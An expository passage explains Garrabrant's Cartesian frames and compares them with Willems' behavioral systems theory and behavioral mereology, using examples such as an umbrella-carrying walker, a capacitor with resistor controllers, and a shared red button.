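Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded by no longer treating the line between agent and environment as a fact about the world. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he starts from a set W of possible worlds and allows many ways of dividing responsibility for which world comes about. A *Cartesian frame* over W is a triple

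C = (A, E, ·),

where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and · is a function that assigns a world a·e in W to every pair of options. If both sets are finite, the frame is a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and worlds as entries.

In Garrabrant's main example, someone going for a walk decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

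| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The four entries are the possible worlds: ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, ns the one with neither, and so on. In other frames, a world can be a whole history and an option a whole policy for responding to events, so a matrix can also describe something that takes time. Replacing each world with a pair of payoffs would give a game in the normal form used in game theory. But a frame contains no payoffs, and it describes only what the agent could do, not what it will do.

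### What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

A property of the world corresponds to a set S of worlds, namely those that have the property. Garrabrant defines three powers over such a set:

- The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, so that a·e is in S for every e.
- The agent can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- The agent can *control* S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

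The walker controls {ur, us}, the property of having an umbrella, because the top row lies inside this set and the bottom row outside it. The walker can ensure staying dry, {ur, us, ns}, by taking the umbrella but cannot prevent it, because the sun might shine. The walker can prevent getting wet, {nr}, but cannot ensure it. These definitions concern sets of worlds, and so differ from Willems' notion of a controllable behavior, in which any past can lead to any future.

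Garrabrant's sets replace the *outputs* of a dualistic agent. We no longer have to decide whether a speaker's output is a movement of the mouth or the resulting words, because the speaker can ensure properties of both.

### What an agent can observe

In place of inputs, Garrabrant uses the ability to make a choice depend on a fact. An agent can *observe* S if for any two of its options a₀ and a₁ it also has an option a that amounts to "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". Precisely, for every e,

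a·e = a₀·e if a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e if a·e is not in S.

The walker above cannot observe rain, because neither row means "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". A walker who looks out of the window first has four options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

For any two of these rows, some row agrees with one under rain and with the other under sun. The informed walker therefore observes {ur, nr}, the property that it rains. This walker also controls properties that the uninformed one does not, such as {ur, ns}, the property that the umbrella matches the weather. The definition is strict enough that if we delete the last row, which no sensible walker would choose, the walker no longer observes rain.

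*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives an equivalent definition that splits the agent in two. One part decides what to do in worlds inside S, and the other decides for worlds outside it. The agent observes S exactly when every pair of their decisions is available. The informed walker consists of a rainy-day walker and a sunny-day walker with two options each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows.

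These definitions have some odd results. Garrabrant adds a third column for a meteor that strikes before the walker is born, with the same world m in all four rows. Every row now contains m, so the walker controls nothing, although it can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. The walker also counts as observing {m}, although it does not exist in that world, because all the rows agree in the meteor's column and so satisfy any instruction about what to do there. Garrabrant defines an operation called *assuming* that deletes columns, and assuming that no meteor strikes restores the walker's control.

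### Why no set is both controlled and observed

Garrabrant's first theorem states that if the environment has at least one option, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable in the same frame.

To see why, suppose that the agent controls S. Then it has an option a₁ whose row lies inside S and another, a₀, whose row lies outside S. If it also observed S, it would have an option a that matches a₀ whenever S holds and a₁ otherwise. For any column e, if a·e is in S, it must equal a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it must equal a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so no such option exists.

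The condition on the environment is needed because the definitions refer to every e. If there are no columns, any agent with at least one option automatically satisfies the definitions, so it controls and observes every set.

By the same argument, if S is observable, each column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S holds. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the uninformed walker's matrix, the weather alone determines whether it rains, but rain is not observable because the walker lacks the rows needed to respond to it. The condition also implies that any set an agent can both ensure and observe is inevitable, because it contains every world in the matrix.

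The extreme cases sound paradoxical. A bystander with a single option observes everything, because with one row it has no choices to vary. An agent that can pick any of the four worlds by itself, while the environment has a single column, observes only what is trivially true or false. Garrabrant concedes that it seems strange to call an all-powerful agent blind. He replies that "observing" here means being able to base a choice on a fact, and an agent cannot base a choice on a fact that the choice determines.

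### Changing the frame

The *dual* of a frame exchanges agent and environment:

C* = (E, A, ⋆), with e ⋆ a = a·e.

Swapping agent and environment transposes the matrix. In the dual of the informed walker's frame, the rows are "rain" and "sun", and the weather, as agent, controls whether it rains. The walker observes this same property in the original frame, as expected from the column test. Calling the weather an agent doesn't imply that it decides anything, because agent and environment have symmetric roles in the mathematics.

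To compare frames over the same worlds, Garrabrant uses *morphisms*. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that

a·h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a and f. It lets the agent of C deal with the environment of D. One can translate the agent's option forwards with g or the environment's option backwards with h, and the resulting world is the same.

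If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can, and in this sense is at least as strong. Every entry in row g(a) of D also appears in row a of C, so if row a lies inside S, row g(a) does too. A morphism from the uninformed walker's frame to the informed walker's maps each option and each kind of weather to itself. No morphism goes the other way, because only the informed walker can ensure that the umbrella matches the weather.

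Cartesian frames are mathematically identical to *Chu spaces*, which consist of two sets and a function that assigns a value to each pair of elements, one from each set. Mathematicians study Chu spaces mainly in category theory, as a common generalization of matrices, algebras, ordered sets and related structures.

Different matrices can represent the same situation. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) treat rows with identical entries as one act, and treat identical columns the same way. They call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if deleting duplicates leaves matrices that differ only in the names of the options.

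Duplicates often appear when we describe the worlds less finely. Given a function p from W to a smaller set V, we can replace each entry w in the matrix by p(w). If all that matters is whether the walker stays dry, the uninformed walker's frame becomes

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | dry | dry |
| No umbrella | wet | dry |

The informed walker's four rows become (dry, dry), (wet, dry), (dry, dry) and (wet, dry). Deleting duplicates gives the same matrix. Looking out of the window makes no difference to someone who only wants to stay dry and doesn't mind carrying an umbrella.

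Coarsening can change what an agent observes but not what it controls, since the agent controls a coarse property exactly when it controls the corresponding set of finer worlds. If the worlds record only the weather, both of the uninformed walker's rows become (rain, sun). These identical rows merge into one, and an agent with one row observes everything, including rain. Whether an agent observes a fact therefore depends partly on how much detail the modeler includes.

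### Subagents

A company is an agent in one description, while in another its sales department is the agent and the rest of the company belongs to the environment. To relate such descriptions, Garrabrant and colleagues define *subagents*. Let D = (V, E, ·) be the frame of a team, and let Z = (B, F, ⋆) be a frame whose "worlds" are the team's options V. One member's choice b and the colleagues' choices f together determine the team's option b ⋆ f. The outside environment e then determines the world,

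(b ⋆ f)·e.

The member's environment consists of the pairs (f, e), so it includes both the colleagues and the outside world. A frame C is a subagent of D if some Z produces C from D in this way, up to duplicate rows and columns.

An *additive* subagent has fewer options but faces the same environment. A walker who vows never to go out without an umbrella is an additive subagent of the walker before the vow. A *multiplicative* subagent is like a member of a team, where some combination of the members' choices can produce each of the team's options. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of an additive one. That is, the team first commits to some of its options, and the member then helps choose among them.

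Reasoning in the other direction, from parts to a whole, is easy to get wrong. The *sum* of two frames describes an agent that also chooses which of the two situations to face. Garrabrant claimed that this agent controls only what it could control in one of the two situations. Ramana Kumar found a counterexample with two worlds, x and y. In one situation the agent can ensure x but not y, and in the other it can ensure y but not x, so it controls nothing in either. But an agent that can choose between the situations controls which world results. Garrabrant, who had thought the proof trivial, withdrew the claim.

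Subagents can also represent the passage of time. In a summary for his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah illustrates this with a game of chess between Alice and Bob. If Alice's options are complete strategies, she does not observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. But we can treat her first move as part of the environment, an operation called *externalizing*. The remaining subagent makes all her later decisions and does observe Bob's first move. As the game goes on, Alice's successive subagents control less and observe more.

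### Two people and a button

Shah's simplest example of a team is Alice and Bob, who can each press a red button. There are two possible worlds, in which the button is pressed or not. If nobody else is involved, the team's environment has only one option, and its frame, without duplicates, is

| | Only option |
|---|---|
| At least one presses | pressed |
| Neither presses | not pressed |

The team controls the button. For Alice alone, Bob is part of the environment:

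| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice does not press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button is pressed but cannot prevent it. Bob's frame is the same with the names exchanged.

Alice's and Bob's personal frames do not determine the frame of their team. Suppose that a third person, Charlie, can also press the button. Alice's matrix now has four columns, one for each combination of Bob's and Charlie's choices. The three in which somebody else presses are identical, and deleting the duplicates leaves the matrix she had before. The same is true of Bob's. But the team of Alice and Bob no longer controls the button, because its frame now has a column for Charlie pressing, in which the button is pressed whatever they do.

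Garrabrant's *tensor*, an operation that joins agents into a team, keeps every environment compatible with both personal frames. In this example it keeps two columns, one where Alice and Bob decide the outcome and one where the button is pressed regardless. If we know there is no Charlie, the second column is spurious, and Garrabrant introduced variants called *sub-tensors* that can leave it out. The ambiguity also disappears if the worlds record who pressed the button, because each personal frame then shows whether Charlie is present, and the two together determine the team's frame.

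### Where the free choice comes from

A Cartesian frame takes choice as basic, so, as Shah points out, it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. If the laws and the starting conditions fix everything, the agent will take one particular option. The other rows of the matrix describe things that will not happen, and the physical history alone does not determine their entries.

Garrabrant presents a frame as a first-person perspective added to an impersonal list of possible worlds, and as an approximation with known limits. He does not claim that physics contains free choices. On his view, we can picture reality as one huge static object in which some parts look like functions of others at certain levels of description. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he gave the example of two calculators. In full physical detail, neither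 calculator's state is a function of the other's, but in a high-level model, one's state can be a function of the other's. An agent whose choice determines an outcome would be another such pattern. Shah similarly reads frames as a model of how agency looks "from the inside", to be used once someone has decided to treat part of the world as making choices.

This is a reasonable defense of frames as descriptions, but it does not solve the five-and-ten problem. A frame for that problem has a row "take five" with the entry $5 and a row "take ten" with the entry $10, so the better row is obvious. But whoever writes down the matrix has already filled in both entries, and the program's difficulty was working out the second one when it could prove that it would not take the ten.

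The mathematics of Cartesian frames does not show which parts of the world deserve to be called agents. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while ice sheets melt or stay frozen. The definitions still apply, and the atmosphere can ensure that the climate is not cool. Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

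### From frames to factored sets

The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues is a version that Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote for philosophers. It presents frames as a theory of the acts that decision theory usually takes for granted, and leaves adding probabilities over the environment's options to future work. Kumar formalized Cartesian frames in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs, as he mentioned in the discussion of Garrabrant's 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*.

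Garrabrant had moved on to the subject of that talk because frames still assumed too much. He told AXRP that he had wanted to derive notions such as time, but that the function from A × E to W, which frames take as given, needed to be derived too. Writing the options as a product also assumes that one can vary the agent's option and the environment's option independently, and he wanted to explain that independence.

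A *factored set* is a set together with a list of questions about its elements, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one element. "Is there an umbrella?" and "Does it rain?" factor the walker's four worlds. With the meteor there are five worlds, and because five is prime, no two questions with more than one answer each can factor them. Garrabrant handles this case by treating the possible worlds as the answers to a further question about a larger factored set, so that several elements can belong to the same world. The function of a Cartesian frame is then one of the questions that can be asked about the larger set.

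The idea of a subagent partly carries over to the new setting, where C is a subagent of D if, once we know what D does, we learn nothing more about the world from what C does. A department that affects the world only through its company's official decisions is a subagent of the company in this sense. Unlike the old condition, the new one stays the same when C and the world trade places, and Garrabrant suspected that something might be lost. He also said he felt more confused than before about how to define an agent. The introduction to *Finite Factored Sets* left embedded agency to future writing.

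A later post, *Boundaries vs Frames*, compares frames with *boundaries*, which divide a world already made up of separate objects into an inside and an outside. Every boundary can be rewritten as a frame, but some frames cut across the objects and correspond to no boundary.

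## Willems' framework and Cartesian frames compared

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Willems' behaviors with Cartesian frames, so a reader has to draw any parallel from the definitions. In slides from October 2020, Garrabrant named three conceptual parents of Cartesian frames: Hutter's agent model, Judea Pearl's theory of causality and game theory. He did not list Willems' work. Some mathematicians have built on Willems' work to study how systems combine. In *Behavioral Mereology* (2021), Fong, Myers and Spivak developed a general logic of parts and wholes from his approach. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) translates machines with inputs and outputs, whose steps may be random, into a "Jan Willems-style" theory of behaviors.

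### A set of possibilities before any division

Both frameworks begin with a set of possibilities and then draw a division, between input and output for Willems and between agent and environment for Garrabrant. Garrabrant's set W of worlds corresponds to Willems' universum, and the worlds that occur in a frame's matrix, which Garrabrant and colleagues call its *image*, correspond to the behavior. The set does not determine the division in either framework. The law V′ = I′ + I does not specify which variable is the input, and the same four worlds can belong to a frame with a walker as agent and the weather as environment, or to one with these roles swapped.

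Exchanging plant and controller leaves P ∩ C unchanged, so the intersection does not record which is which. In a Cartesian frame, exchanging agent and environment generally produces a different frame, in which different sets of worlds are controllable.

Willems dropped the labels "input" and "output", but his systems still have fixed variables and connect by sharing them. Garrabrant wanted to avoid assuming one particular way of dividing the world into variables, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists this assumption as a problem with traditional models of agency. A Cartesian frame has no variables, so its rows and columns need not correspond to any list of them.

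### Translating a capacitor into a frame

Take the capacitor w′ = u again, with voltage w and current u. At time zero it holds either 1 or 2 volts, and a designer can leave its port open or connect a one-ohm resistor. Both controllers have the form u = −kw, with k = 0 for the open port and k = 1 for the resistor. If the designer's choices are the rows and the starting voltages are the columns, each entry is the voltage from time zero on:

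| | Start at 1 volt | Start at 2 volts |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| k = 1 | e^(−t) | 2e^(−t) |

This is a Cartesian frame over the set of voltage histories. Let S be the set of histories in which w tends to 0. The second row lies inside S and the first lies outside it, so S is a controllable set of worlds. The matrix has the same form as the one for the walker who doesn't know the weather, with the starting voltage in place of rain or sun.

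Like that walker, the designer does not observe the column. To observe the starting voltage, the designer would also need mixed options, such as draining a capacitor that starts at 1 volt and holding one that starts at 2. Neither controller does this, although the resistor's current responds to the voltage at every moment. A nonlinear device could do it by drawing no current at 2 volts and behaving like the resistor at 1 volt and below. The opposite option, holding at 1 and draining from 2, requires memory. A voltage falling from 2 reaches 1 after about 0.7 time units, and a device without memory would then draw the same current as if the capacitor had started at 1.

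The rows are the designer's options, not the resistor's. In Willems' terms, these options are the family 𝒞 of admissible controllers, and all the feedback takes place within a row. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their idea of an agent fits Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A resistor has no such power, because its law leaves no options. If the resistor were the agent, its frame would have a single row, so it would control nothing and, by Garrabrant's definition, observe everything.

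### Empty and crowded entries

A Cartesian frame needs exactly one world for each pair of options, but an interconnection can have no trajectories, one or many. Two more controllers do not meet the frame's requirement. A wire imposes w = 0, which fits neither starting voltage, so both of its entries are empty. The other controller imposes no law and leaves the current u to whoever else connects something to the port, so its first entry would have to hold every possible voltage history that starts at 1.

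We can easily repair the crowded entries by adding to the columns what other people do with the port, which the description leaves out. A column then specifies a starting voltage and the path that u would follow if the designer left it free. This makes no difference in the rows k = 0 and k = 1. The row without a law now contains some histories that tend to 0 and some that do not, so it neither ensures nor prevents S. The drawback is that a column now describes what somebody would do in circumstances that may never arise, which is information that a set of trajectories does not contain.

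Empty entries are a more serious problem. Suppose each entry is a set of trajectories, which covers the empty, ordinary and crowded cases. If ensuring S means that every trajectory in a row belongs to S, then the wire ensures both that the voltage tends to 0 and that it rises to a thousand volts, because its entries contain no trajectory that could violate either condition. Willems' theorem that interconnection can place the poles of an uncontrollable plant also relies on counting empty entries as successes. The controller that "stabilizes" two savings accounts by forbidding a gap between them has an empty entry in every column that starts with a gap.

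Under regular feedback no entry is empty, because any past of the plant can continue together with any past of the controller. For an entry to contain only one trajectory, the joined system must also be autonomous. In the linear case, regular feedback and autonomy together are enough. The two pasts matter only through the starting states, which are n(P) + n(C) numbers. Under regular feedback the joined system also has state dimension n(P) + n(C), so if it is autonomous, that many constants fix a trajectory. Since the two numbers are equal and every combination of starting states has at least one trajectory, each combination has exactly one.

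The controller's starting state must then appear somewhere in the frame. For the controller with memory z that obeys z′ = w and u = −2w − z, and a capacitor that starts at 1 volt, the voltage follows (1 − t)e^(−t) if z starts at 0 and (1 + t)e^(−t) if z starts at −2. A designer who sets the memory before connecting the controller can count the starting value of z as part of the row. Otherwise that value belongs to the environment. If the joined system still has a free variable, such as a visitor's push on a door, the columns must also specify that variable's path.

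Garrabrant and colleagues ensure unique entries in a similar way when they split a team into two players. They sort the team's options into groups. One player picks a group, and the other picks a rule that selects one option from every group. In Willems' terms, both choices are subsets of the team's options, and their intersection always has exactly one member.

The capacitor's histories from time zero on can be grouped by starting voltage in the same way. Connecting the resistor leaves one history in each group. Connecting the wire leaves one history in the group that starts at zero volts and none in the others. If no law constrains the port, every history remains.

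### Two meanings of "controllable"

Willems calls a system controllable if any past can lead to any future, a definition that doesn't involve an agent. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a set of worlds is controllable if an agent can both ensure and prevent it, so controllability depends on the agent's options.

Controllability in Willems' sense and control in a Cartesian frame do not imply each other. The behavior w′ = u is controllable whatever components the designer has, but if the designer has only the resistor, the frame has a single row and the designer controls no set of worlds. The behavior of the savings accounts, w₁′ = w₁ + u and w₂′ = w₂ + u, is not controllable, but a saver who can choose between u = 0 and u = −2w₁ controls whether the first balance tends to zero. If that balance starts at 1, it grows as e^t under the first rule and shrinks as e^(−t) under the second.

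The accounts also show how an obstacle to controllability in Willems' sense appears in a frame. If each column is a pair of starting balances, the column determines what happens to the gap between them, whichever row the saver picks.

For a controllable behavior, the remaining difference is whether the choice can depend on the past. Willems' definition allows this, since it only requires that every past have some trajectory connecting it to the desired future. To ensure something in a Cartesian frame, a single row has to work in every column. Suppose the capacitor should be empty after one unit of time. This takes a constant current of −1 if it starts at 1 volt and −2 if it starts at 2 volts. If the columns are these starting voltages, no fixed current works in both, but if the rows can be plans that depend on the starting voltage, the plan "set the current to minus the starting voltage"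 does.

If the agent has a plan for every way of responding to the past, Willems' controllability lets it ensure any future after some delay. An agent that cannot observe the past may be unable to do this.

### Time, wholes and direction

Willems' definitions of controllability, state and autonomy all refer to a past and a future. The worlds of a Cartesian frame may be histories, but the definitions used for frames never refer to earlier and later moments. Interconnection, the part of Willems' theory closest to frames, does not need time either. Adam and Dahleh describe it for systems defined only by a universum and a behavior, without a time set.

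The frameworks also differ in whether the parts fully determine the whole. Two behaviors have only one intersection, whereas Alice's and Bob's personal frames for the red button left open whether a third person could press it too. To describe the button in Willems' framework, let a = 1 if Alice presses, b = 1 if Bob presses and r = 1 if the button goes down, with each variable 0 otherwise. Alice and Bob impose no laws, but the button is a part with its own law, which is that r = 1 exactly when a = 1 or b = 1. This law allows four combinations of a, b and r. If Charlie can press as well, eliminating his variable leaves a weaker law that allows a fifth combination, r = 1 with a = b = 0.

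Charlie's presence therefore shows up in the law of one of the parts. A personal frame loses this information because it lists only the final outcome. Eliminating a and b from the two behaviors loses it too, because both then leave r unrestricted.

Both frameworks treat the two sides of a division symmetrically, but some interfaces have a direction. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in AI agents built on language models. A learned model writes text, and engineered software, the *runtime*, parses it, runs a search or a program and adds the result to the model's next input. The runtime also controls permissions, retries, stopping rules and memory formats, which reach the model only if the runtime writes them into that input. Forging a search result would not change whether the model had requested a search, so this interface needs Willems' special terminals for information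 processing. "Cartesian" here refers to a boundary that engineers built and can use to log and restrict what crosses it, whereas the boundary in Garrabrant's frames is a choice of description. The paper argues, without new experiments, that the narrow interface makes agents easier to oversee but sensitive to small changes in prompts and formats. It also predicts that the boundary will weaken as training on the results of tool use moves decisions about stopping, memory and recovery into the model. The format of the exchange can stay the same during this shift, so one cannot tell from the interface's position where the decisions are made.

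### Parts that allow and ensure

Behavioral mereology, a formal study of parts and wholes, is a possible link between the frameworks. Fong and colleagues describe a system by the set of its possible behaviors, and a part by what can be seen of those behaviors when looking only at that part. Behaviors of two parts are *compatible* if some behavior of the whole includes both. In one of their examples, a bicycle's wheel turns at least r times as fast as its pedals, or faster when the rider coasts. If r = 3, a pedal speed of 2 is compatible with any wheel speed of 6 or more.

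They then define two ways in which a constraint on one part affects another. Smithe and Gavranović (2019), in *Behavioral Mereology*, a blog post about this work, write them out as follows. Let φ be a constraint on part P, and let q be a behavior of part Q:

- φ *allows* q, written ◇φ(q), if at least one behavior of P that is compatible with q satisfies φ.
- q *ensures* φ, written □φ(q), if every behavior of P that is compatible with q satisfies φ.

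On the bicycle, a wheel speed of 6 ensures that the pedals turn no faster than 2, though they may be standing still.

Fong and colleagues use these notions to restate Willems' theory. A behavior is controllable if every past is compatible with every future after some delay. The controlled behavior consists of the plant behaviors that the controller's constraint allows. The control problem is to find a constraint on the controller that makes the plant meet a requirement ψ, and its general solution is □ψ, the set of all controller behaviors that ensure ψ. (Their version of observability appears to contain a slip. They say that b₁ is observable from b₂ if b₁ determines b₂, but in Willems' usage b₂ has to determine b₁.)

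The reason that □ψ is the general solution is a rule connecting the two operators:

φ entails □ψ if and only if ◇φ entails ψ.

The left side means that φ admits only controller behaviors that ensure the requirement ψ, and the right side means that every plant behavior allowed by φ meets ψ. So □ψ is the least restrictive controller that works. For example, if ψ is the requirement that the valve be shut, □ψ is the canonical controller that locks the valve's lever.

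Behavioral mereology can also describe Cartesian frames. For a frame in which A and E are not empty, the behaviors of the whole are all the pairs (a, e), and its three parts are the agent's option, the environment's option and the resulting world. Fong and colleagues call two parts *strongly disjoint* if every behavior of one is compatible with every behavior of the other. A and E are strongly disjoint because the whole includes every pair. The agent can ensure S in Garrabrant's sense exactly when at least one of its options ensures S in the sense of behavioral mereology.

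Their model of foxes and rabbits is already such a frame. Any starting number of foxes can occur with any starting number of rabbits, and the two numbers determine everything that follows. Suppose the rabbits would grow by half per step without foxes, and each fox takes away one percentage point of growth:

r₁ = r₀(1.5 − 0.01f₀).

Whatever r₀ is, the rabbits increase by 30% in the first step with 20 foxes and decline by half with 100. Someone who decides how many foxes to release therefore controls whether the rabbits decline, but cannot ensure that there are between 80 and 120 rabbits after the first step, because that also depends on r₀.

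The parts of an interconnection are not always strongly disjoint. For example, the wire is incompatible with a start at 1 volt. The language of Fong and colleagues can also describe such cases, so it is more general than Cartesian frames.

It also leaves out choice. In another of their examples, a glass of water loses a fixed fraction of its difference from room temperature at each step. If the room is at 20 degrees and the fraction is one half, a glass at 50 degrees must have been at 80 one step earlier. The later temperature then "ensures" the earlier one in their sense, although nobody can change the past. A frame doesn't prevent this either, so its author has to decide which things the agent can vary and list only those as rows.

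### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* is about how to understand an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Willems' framework helps most with the question of where such an agent ends and its surroundings begin. A part of the world can influence the rest without fixed channels for observation and action, as the door closer does. Cartesian frames rest on the assumption that every option on one side can occur with every option on the other, and regular feedback provides a physical test of this assumption. A resistor and a capacitor pass the test, but a door and its closer fail it, so a frame that varied their motions separately would contain combinations that never occur.

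The framework does not explain choice, because the designer stands outside both plant and controller. We can try to bring the designer's choice inside by making k a variable of the system:

w′ = −kw, k′ = 0.

This system is autonomous, and its trajectories include all four histories in the matrix. Two constants, k and the starting voltage, fix each trajectory. The set of trajectories does not mark k as a choice or the starting voltage as a circumstance. The frame adds this distinction, and its dual reverses it, so that somebody chooses how far to charge the capacitor and has to accept whatever is connected to it.

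If the laws also describe how the designer decides, the behavior no longer even contains the alternatives. Suppose the designer wants the capacitor drained and always acts accordingly. This adds the law k = 1 and removes the top row of the matrix. The remaining behavior has no trajectory in which the designer leaves the port open, so it does not determine what would have happened in that case. The program that had to choose between five and ten dollars faced the same difficulty. To compare the options, the designer needs the larger set of trajectories allowed without the law k = 1, but that set does not describe how the designer decides.

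Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the outside observer an explicit part of their theory. They consider an agent and an environment that change in discrete steps, along with a set of acceptable joint states. The agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty set R of acceptable joint states that the system never leaves once inside. Their theorem states that an observer can then attribute consistent beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

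A thermostat illustrates this. Suppose it switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 20, and the room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The system cycles through four joint states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees. But the same four pairs also let an observer read the room as holding beliefs about the thermostat, for example that the heater is on when the room is at 20 degrees. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are nearly symmetric, and that the observer decides which part is the agent and what its goal is.

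Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might eliminate the observer by studying every possible division into agent and environment, every goal and every way of achieving it, perhaps using category theory. The category of all Cartesian frames over W already contains the divisions, but it does not include goals or a test for which divisions correspond to physically separable parts.
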